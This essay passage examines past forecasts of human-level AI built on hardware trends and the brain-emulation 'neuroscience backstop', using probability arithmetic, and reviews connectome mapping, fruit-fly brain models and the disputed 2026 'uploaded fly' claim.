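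Hanson pointed out that if AI progress depended only on hardware, and adding researchers never made each of them less productive, then oddly the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

If the premise means that hardware alone is enough for human-level AI, it has failed. By Moravec's own estimate, the largest supercomputers had the brain's computing power in 2005, and a $10,000 graphics chip, the V100, had it by 2020. Grace calculated in 2015 that the computing power Moravec thought the brain needed would cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if he was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 came to $1,000 an hour at the same prices. Grace also questioned Moravec's insistence on a $1,000 machine. Used for forty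 hours a week over a few years, such a machine would cost about 16 cents an hour, far less than people earn, and she expected someone to build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. On her view of the economics, the hardware was ready a decade earlier than Moravec had said, which makes the absence of human-level AI harder to explain if only hardware matters.

The weaker claim, that computing power determines how fast AI advances, has held up better, for a reason that neither man spelled out in 1998. Hanson, who had raised the problems that seemed limited by knowledge, asked whether the premise might fail for the "terabytes of accumulated knowledge" that Moravec thought intelligence required, but Moravec did not answer. Carlsmith observes that in machine learning, training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Where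 this works, more computing can partly make up for missing knowledge, so Hanson's distinction between problems limited by knowledge and problems limited by computing is less firm than it seemed.

Forecasters should also have counted the computing needed for training. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. An estimate of the brain's speed corresponds to the computing needed to run a finished system, and by itself is little help in estimating how much is needed to produce one. In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his brain estimates to forecast how much computing training would take.

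In 1998, Moravec predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, would learn from big sets of training data, and that manufacturers would copy the results into large numbers of cheap robots. This prediction weakens his argument that AI had to wait for cheap machines. If one expensive training run can serve millions of copies, it makes sense to spend far more than $1,000 on the computer that does the training.

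He also told Hanson that Microsoft "or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more computing power, and that commercial competition would find the best balance between machines and people. Companies have since done this. In the 1990s, weapons laboratories had the supercomputers and AI researchers made do with workstations. By the end of 2025, five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to a TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993, because AI data centres were taking so many of the chips.

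## Brain science as the fallback route to AI

Forecasters who had predicted when hardware would be powerful enough for human-level AI still had to explain where the programs would come from. Many relied on the neuroscience backstop, the argument that AI could be built by copying the brain. The brain is a physical object that already produces human-level intelligence, and neuroscientists' instruments for studying it were improving.

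Supporters of the brain-science route disagreed about how much of the brain to copy. In 1997 Bostrom wanted to find the brain's learning rules and starting layout, then let a network learn the rest. Supporters of whole brain emulation wanted to copy one particular brain in detail, without necessarily understanding it. Legg wanted only hints from the brain for a design that engineers would otherwise work out themselves.

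### Copying the principles

Bostrom first set aside CYC, a program into which a team had typed facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He thought it might be useful but would never persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was coming. He preferred a machine that learned as a child does. Such a machine would need fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and a rich stream of sensory input. The input would be easy to supply because cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed.

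Besides doubting how well backpropagation would scale, he noted that it needs to be given the error for every output neuron, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends fire together, needs no teacher. It could not explain everything the brain learns, so he expected to add learning from reward and perhaps other rules. Still, he thought the brain used very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them.

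Bostrom was more worried about the initial network. If every human ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to decipher each one separately. He argued that the cortex, which does most high-level thinking, does not depend on such specialized circuits. His best evidence was that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Patients with even large cortical injuries early in life often recover the lost functions because other areas take them over. The cortex also has much the same layers and connections in every region, and even in different species.

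Whales and dolphins were an obvious difficulty, because they have much bigger cortices than people but no human-level language. Bostrom answered that a few basic settings, such as an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships, might account for the difference. He added that human intelligence had evolved so quickly that evolution had little time to build much specific content into the new tissue.

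He concluded that the fallback route might need very little neuroscience, and he based his guess of 2012 on this. In support, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that better electrodes, scanners and drugs were on the way.

The evidence suggests that the cortex acquires much of its structure by learning. But a learning rule can be short and still be hard to find. The ferret experiment showed that auditory cortex can learn to process images, but not how it does so. Bostrom's argument was about how short the rule is, while his date depended on how long it would take to find. Researchers also still had to explain the older parts of the brain. Bostrom acknowledged that people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and that no other region takes over.

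### Copying the whole brain

Emulating a brain would not require anyone to discover the principles of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which draws on a workshop they held in Oxford in May 2007, describes how it might work. A laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them under a microscope. Software would trace the neurons through the images, find the synapses and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model, connected to a simulated or robotic body. If the model was accurate enough, it would behave as the original brain would.

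This approach relies on the difference between knowing how a brain is put together and knowing why it works. To build an emulation, researchers would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They could in principle run it without ever learning how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would still need some theory to decide which data mattered and to test whether the copy was right.

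Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from high-level modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9. For most levels, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the first year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. They used two trends, expecting processing power per dollar to rise tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

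| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
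| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

They gave no dates for levels 1, 2 and 11. Memory seemed less of an obstacle than speed. They expected $1 million to buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019, and for level 6 by 2029.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the supercomputer trend, a project with $1 million could do it by 2033. On the slower trend, the same project would take until 2068. They estimated that $1 billion would bring the date forward 19 years, to 2049, so on the slower trend only a project with that much money would succeed before mid-century.

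The actual price of computing has ended up between the two trends. In January 2025, $1 million would have bought about a thousand RTX 5080 graphics cards, with a combined theoretical peak of 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. The supercomputer trend implies about 4 × 10^19 for that year, some 750 times more. The ordinary trend implies about 2 × 10^15, which the cards exceed by a factor of 27. A brain model would run well below the peak, because the processors would have to exchange signals constantly.

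All these dates are for computers. Sandberg and Bostrom had no comparable trend for imaging a whole brain at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which the workshop thought necessary, or for working out from an image what a synapse does. Computers improve because businesses and consumers pay for them, but few people were working on handling large numbers of tissue blocks or on recognising cell types automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom called progress on these problems the hardest to forecast. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, biologists in 2008 still lacked detailed measurements of how the cells behave electrically, though they had published the complete wiring of its nervous system in 1986.

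Nobody knew, either, whether the brain has a practical scale at which an emulation could leave out the finer details, a property that Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following every atom, because the small-scale events average out, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has scale separation and proposed testing this by emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at different levels of detail. If the brain turned out to have no such scale, they wrote, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

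### Chalmers's argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, made the case for emulation as a short deductive argument. The wiki article *Emulation argument for human-level AI* gives its steps, which in slightly different words are:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

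By AI, Chalmers means human-level intelligence. The things that might prevent it include catastrophes such as a nuclear war.

The best-known opponents of the first premise are the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses quantum states inside its cells. Bostrom had set this idea aside as implausible in 1997. For brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom assume only the weaker premise that a computer can calculate what the brain does, or that any part it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. Someone who believes that the mind is more than physical could accept this premise.

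The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is a prediction about scanning, modelling and computers rather than a philosophical claim. Chalmers also uses "before long" loosely enough to allow centuries. A reader could accept every step and still think Kurzweil's 2029 or Moravec's 2040 absurd. The argument supports the claim that human-level AI is possible and will probably come eventually, but forecasters cannot derive a date from it.

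Disputes about the third premise usually concern consciousness. Some people doubt that an emulation could have experiences, and some think human intelligence depends on having them. If AI means a system that can do what people do, the first objection is irrelevant, because an emulation that could do an office job would qualify whether or not it felt anything. The second matters only if lacking experiences would change how the emulation behaves, in which case it would not be an accurate copy.

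Speed is a more practical difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power was the bottleneck. An emulation that took three years to do a day's thinking would meet Chalmers's standard but not the HLMI standard, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than a human worker.

### Looking to the brain for hints

In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg explained how he used neuroscience. For years people had told him that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had nothing to do with AGI. But neuroscientists had evidence that the brain does it, using a method called temporal difference learning. The learner predicts how much reward is coming, makes a new prediction a moment later, and uses the difference between the two to correct the first. Legg took this as a good hint that a workable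 AGI could use the same method. He found further hints in the brain's ability to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting without one, and in the way it rewards itself for finding informative cues. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, "the space in which a working design is known to exist contracts exponentially".

If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about a thousandth of them and twenty leave about a millionth. But nobody knows how many designs there were at the start, and if there were 2^1000, twenty hints would still leave 2^980. Hints can also overlap, so a new one may mostly exclude designs that earlier ones already had. Legg had a good reason to read neuroscience papers, but he could not derive a date from the hints. The commenter he was answering had already raised this problem, saying that he had read a fair share of such papers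 without getting the impression that anything in them was distinctly relevant to AGI, and that he saw no timeline for when things would become clearer.

Legg expected neuroscience to help more with some parts of the brain than others. Leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning and would understand it within ten years. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He thought biologists would soon have much more detailed wiring diagrams, but he did not expect these to explain much by themselves, and methods for observing the cortex at work were limited. Bostrom had based his argument on the cortex, where Legg expected the least help from neuroscience.

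Hints from brain science are also a poor fallback. They speed up engineers who are already making progress on a design, but if the engineers fail, the hints alone don't provide a working system. Of these proposals, only brain emulation was meant to produce AI without anyone understanding intelligence, and even its supporters expected to need some understanding.

### What the backstop did to the dates

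Most forecasters used the brain-science backstop as a general reassurance, but the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a calculator that turned it into a number. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes the calculator, a web application called The Uncertain Future. According to the project's own description, reposted on Ecosyste.ms, it was developed mainly in the summer of 2008 and its release was announced in December 2009. Rayhawk and colleagues thought that the best-known futurists each told a single story about the future, and that even experts become too confident in stories they can easily picture. The calculator instead asked users for a probability for each part of the problem and worked out what their answers implied. Rayhawk and colleagues found that many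 users gave their favourite scenario less than half of their total probability.

The calculator asked separately about two kinds of AI. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines neuromorphic AI as a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to duplicate general intelligence, which programmers could build without understanding all of it. Non-neuromorphic AI would come from a theory of intelligence. For the neuromorphic kind, the help page *A5 Math* gives this formula for any year:

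P(neuromorphic AI) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough brain knowledge).

A user who gave these 90%, 80% and 50% for 2050 would get 36%. The calculator worked out the hardware probability from the price of computing, the budget of the best-funded project and the amount of computing the brain needs. For brain knowledge, users chose a curve over future years, which could be a ready-made one. The curve for Kurzweil had its midpoint in 2029. Another, based on a neurobiologist's doubts that a computer could encode the brain's software at all, had its midpoint in 2266.

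For non-neuromorphic AI, users simply chose when they expected it. The calculator then combined the two, using the formula in *A6 Math*:

P(AI) = P(neuromorphic) + P(other) − P(neuromorphic) × P(other).

Suppose a user gives neuromorphic AI a 30% chance by 2050 and other AI 40%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.12 = 58%. The 0.12 is the chance that both arrive, which would otherwise be counted twice. Including the neuromorphic route moves this user's median date for human-level AI from after 2050 to before it.

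That result assumes the two routes are independent, so that learning of the programmers' failure would leave the 30% unchanged. At the other extreme, copying the brain would succeed only in futures where other AI also succeeds, so the backstop would add nothing and the total would be 40%.

The truth probably lies between these, because both routes need cheap computing, money and a society stable enough to keep funding research. Both also fail if AI is impossible on ordinary computers. Neuroscience can help both too, since broad reverse-engineering of the brain counted as non-neuromorphic in the calculator. Bostrom's learning rules and Legg's hints would therefore have raised the 40% as well as the 30%.

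Even one shared cause can make a large difference. For example, suppose neither route can succeed by 2050 unless computing keeps getting cheaper, and the chance of that is 50%. To keep the original totals, the routes must have chances of 60% and 80% if computing does keep getting cheaper. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 92% in that case, or 46% overall. Copying the brain now adds 6 percentage points instead of 18. It works in only 10% of the futures where programmers have failed, because in many of those futures computing stopped getting cheaper.

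Some causes would make the two routes less likely to fail together. Programmers might fail because intelligence is a large collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it. An emulation would copy those tricks along with everything else, so it would work where programming had failed. If the two routes never succeeded in the same future, the combined probability of success would be 70%. Supporters of emulation had this situation in mind, but it requires computing, funding and scanning to go well while AI research goes badly. The causes that affect both routes alike seem likely to matter more.

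The Uncertain Future acknowledged that users' uncertainties were not independent, and suggested that a general speedup or slowdown in technology could affect all of them. In its example, which concerned only the neuromorphic route, builders need less hardware and less knowledge if a coarse copy of the brain is enough, and more of both if they must copy every neuron. Multiplying the probability of having enough hardware by the probability of having enough knowledge then understates the chance of having both. So assuming independence could make neuromorphic AI look too unlikely overall, while overstating its chance of succeeding if other routes fail. Rayhawk and colleagues called the calculator an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to build a more flexible successor.

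### Objections and replies

Engineers built aeroplanes before anyone built an artificial bird, and many people expected AI to arrive similarly, before anyone copied a brain. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor who wrote *On Intelligence*, thought it would be easier to build AI from the brain's general principles than to copy all its detail. Without a theory, someone copying the brain also cannot tell which parts matter for intelligence, as wings do for flight, and which do not, like a bird's beak. Defenders of copying replied that flight rests on a few simple principles and intelligence may not. The Wright brothers could also measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel before they built their first powered aircraft, whereas AI researchers had no comparable test for a single component of intelligence.

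This objection does little to weaken the forecasts, except those that predict brain emulation itself. If AI can be built sooner without copying the brain, as aeroplanes were built without copying birds, then human-level AI will arrive before emulation does, and forecasts based on emulation put it too late.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a more damaging objection in October 2011, when they argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not come by Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that the software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in time would require science to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected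 progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake: the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

If they were right, better instruments would not necessarily bring the end of the work any closer. They also disagreed with Bostrom about the brain's structure. In an extract in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and argued that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Bostrom saw the cortex as much more like the computer, with similar tissue throughout that acquired its functions by learning.

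Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain could not be that complicated, because the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so genes cannot list the connections one by one. Growth must repeat patterns, and experience must supply much of the detail.

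This is a good reply to the claim that evolution designed every circuit, but a weaker one to the brake. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain, and short instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand. Bostrom's argument had the same gap, since a small answer can still take a long time to find. Kurzweil also couldn't show that neuroscience was moving fast enough to overcome the brake, because he had never worked out how many years of research remained.

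Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that nobody has to understand the brain, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This defends emulation, which Allen and Greaves had listed as a separate route, but it works only if their complexity brake does not also apply to emulation, and to some extent it does. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 other chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and that the number was still rising. An emulation would probably need an accurate model of what all of these chemicals do, which is much less than a theory of intelligence but more than microscope images can provide.

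Sandberg and Bostrom themselves raised the remaining objection, that neuroscience would produce some other kind of AI before anyone finished an emulation. If researchers learned to simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently, they might already have a general learning system, and nobody would need to copy a whole person. The hardware requirements also support the objection, because a computer large enough to run an emulation would let AI researchers try experiments that had been too expensive.

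Supporters of emulation replied that researchers might still copy a human brain before they understood why it was intelligent. If a laboratory emulated the brain of a small mammal at a thousandth of normal speed, governments might spend billions on the method. If programmers also found ways to make the model far more efficient, a human emulation could follow within a few years. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly sudden breakthrough possible if scanning or modelling was the last technology to be ready, since fast enough computers would already exist. If computing power came last, emulations of increasingly complex animals would come first, and AI researchers would have more time to learn from them.

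If partial knowledge of the brain produces AI first, human-level AI will arrive before the date forecast for emulation. But the same discoveries would then drive both routes, so a forecaster who expects this can't treat them as independent. In the example above, that forecaster should raise the 40% for other AI and count most of the 30% for neuromorphic AI as already included in it.

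## What brain mapping and simulation have delivered

The best-known attempt to simulate a brain, the Blue Brain project, began in Switzerland in 2005. Bostrom took his figure for detailed simulation from this project. Its team expected to build a software replica of one column of cortex, with 10,000 neurons, in two to three years. In 2009 its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told an audience in Oxford that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union adopted related goals in the Human Brain Project, which it launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, as Schons recounts in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

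The project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Many neuroscientists had objected early on, and in 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Blue Brain's own models grew far beyond one column, and one has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's brain. But nobody had imaged more than about a cubic millimetre of any rodent's brain finely enough to trace its wiring, so the modellers had to assume how most of the neurons were connected. Markram's team could run large models long before anyone had the data to make them accurate. Schons, a physician who led a 2025 review of the field, credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. That assessment is generous, given that a simulated human brain had been promised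 for 2019.

### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review led by Schons (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), divides brain emulation into three parts. Researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the wiring of the same brain after death, and build a computer model that uses both to reproduce behaviour. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs or how quickly it recovers after firing. Modellers adjust those values until the model's activity matches the recordings, and they need further recordings to test the result.

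Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, that has learned from one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, or could report that there was none. Only emulation could have served as the neuroscience backstop, because programmers would still have to invent a learning method for a program that only imitates outputs.

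### The wiring

The first connectome was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and biologists originally planned to assemble it by computer. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the newest fly map, was a graduate student at the British laboratory that did the work. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had already bought a giant computer for the job when he arrived in 1971. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed the microscope images as photographs and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. They published the map in 1986. Schons puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron after inflation, or roughly $5 million for all 302.

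Laboratories still slice brain tissue and photograph it with electron microscopes, but software now lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. This proofreading is the slowest and most expensive part of the work. It takes 20 to 30 minutes per neuron for a fruit fly and can take 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron.

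In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections (*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay). The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault says the proofreading took 33 person-years (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus and Google published a map of a male fly's nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections (Leong, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026), and unlike the 2024 map it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

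For mammals, the most important result is a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025 after a project that cost about $100 million. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse for about two hours, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Modellers most need data that matches activity to wiring, and such data is very rare. But a whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large, and proofreaders have not finished correcting the map of even this piece. The only animals with complete brain maps are about a dozen worms and flies.

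The maps also leave out most of the chemistry. Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about which receptors or transmitters it uses. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the brain's hundreds of signalling chemicals as a problem, and no connectome yet has a full set of molecular labels.

### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists record single neurons either with implanted electrodes or by engineering the cells to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists can now collect about a hundred times as much data at once as in 2008, taking into account both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. Researchers have filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

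| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Imaged, proofreading under way | 70 to 80% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 (brain) | Complete | About 1% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre | 1 to 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | Small samples | Close to 0% |

The zebrafish figure is less impressive than it looks because those recordings sample each neuron only about once a second. Schons wants at least 40 samples a second, ideally 200, to follow the signals between neurons. Human recordings are the furthest behind, partly because researchers cannot ethically engineer people's neurons to glow. They rely instead on electrodes, which record around a thousand neurons at best.

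Small brains can also be hard to record. The fly's neurons are so fine, and so tightly packed in its visual system, that they are hard to tell apart under a microscope. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. Researchers have recorded about half of a worm's neurons while holding it still, but fewer than a third while it moves freely.

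### Models of worms and flies

This helps explain why nobody has a convincing digital worm forty years after the map. A volunteer project called OpenWorm built a detailed model in the 2010s, and the simulated worm in a newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, crawls towards simulated chemicals. Both models simulate a small range of behaviour, often inaccurately. Sceptics treat the worm as proof that emulation does not work. Schons answers, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), that computers of the 1980s could already have run 300 simple neurons, and that what is missing is the data to set the model's parameters. This is a fair defence of emulation in principle, but it does not help the forecasters much, because they expected scans to make up for a lack of theory. The worm suggests that a scan of the wiring alone is not enough.

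Fruit flies have given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a working model with very few assumptions. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold, and all neurons have the same threshold and timing. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error, and is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons involved in feeding, much as it does in real flies. They also used the model to identify circuits for grooming. Separately, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system whose predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments.

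These results are the best evidence so far that wiring alone reveals a good deal of what a brain does, but they may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that flies' brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines their function, whereas learning determines much more of the mammalian cortex's function, as Bostrom had argued. Researchers would therefore need to know a cortex's learning rules to copy it. Most current models, including Shiu's, keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot form lasting memories.

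### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. A video his co-founder had posted shortly before showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering picture of a brain. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining how it was measured. He acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories and that his team had not traced its motor neurons, because the map they used did not cover the body.

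Eon's engineers connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body built by other researchers. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a small, hand-picked set of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

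Most of the behaviour in the video therefore came from the body model. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn a command into coordinated leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script, which made the fly groom when dusty, feed at sugar and otherwise walk, would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals can make such a body move in ways that look like fly behaviour, and that the proper test is whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. Eon had been fairly open about the body model's role in a technical post, where it called the brain activity on screen "somewhat decorative". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation,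 an adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

The critics are right to object to the word "uploaded". Connecting a brain model to a body was useful engineering, but the video adds little to the evidence that a fly's wiring predicts its behaviour. That evidence comes from Shiu's earlier paper. Eon says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls that goal ambitious, "to put it generously".

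The same confusion returned in September. Within days of the male fly map's release, hobbyists had simulated flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Leong took this as a sign of the map's practical value. Mineault was less impressed after looking at the code he could find. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw, and other projects had trained so much extra software around the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. The Doom fly had killed an enemy but had not learned that this was the aim of the game, its builder told the New York Times in a story that Business Standard carried as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026). The new map does remove one of Eon's limitations, since modellers can now include the nerve cord. But Mineault still regards a full loop from sensation to movement, running through an intact connectome, as an open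 research problem.

### From a fly to a person

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and a fly's has about 140,000, so the human brain is larger by a factor of

86,000,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 614,000.

This factor is least troublesome for computing. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, so an eight-hour working day would take 40 days. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would now need about 20,000 graphics chips and would still have these delays. The AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks hold the equivalent of nearly 800 times that number. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be less of an obstacle than processing speed, but memory and the links between chips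 are now the main hardware limits for models of mammalian brains.

The Fudan model also shows that computing power achieves little without data. The team based the model's wiring on an MRI scan of the lead researcher's brain. The scan's resolution was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the team had to guess how individual neurons connect. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, several times fewer than a real one has. The model's activity correlated moderately with scans of the researcher's brain. Markram promised a simulated human brain, and this model has the right number of neurons, but nobody thinks it works like a person's brain.

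Mapping a small animal's brain now costs about $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to one cent per neuron. The images would also fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Schons estimates that even after compression, they would take up a small percentage of all the world's data storage.

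Recording neural activity is the hardest task. According to Schons, the best microscopes can sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, 700 times the current rate, and 17.2 trillion for a person, 860,000 times the current rate. Schons expects whole-brain recordings of mice to be decades away and thinks human ones could be centuries away, if they are possible at all. Recording also faces physical limits, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and every electrode damages some of it.

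Researchers will probably have complete maps of large brains long before they have equally complete recordings of their activity. They would then have to work out what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. Schons proposes training an AI system on small pieces of brain that scientists have both recorded and mapped, in the hope that it could infer the activity everywhere else. A 2021 study of mouse cortex offers some support for this idea, since it found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the approach speculative and unproven, and his schedule for larger brains depends on it.

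### AI as a tool for brain mapping

Bostrom and Kurzweil expected brain science to help build AI, but in brain mapping, AI has mostly helped brain science. The plan to have computers trace neurons through images failed in the early 1970s but works today because AI researchers developed neural networks that recognise objects in pictures. For the male fly, the Google team also used a generative model, the type of program that creates artificial images, to fill small gaps where blocks of tissue had been cut apart, which made the later tracing easier.

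In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and another $7 to $21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER checks whether the result looks like a real neuron and rejects the join if it doesn't. Schons calculates that this makes proofreading about 84 times faster. If that speedup holds across a whole brain, the estimated cost of proofreading falls to about $80 to $250 million, no more than the cost of imaging.

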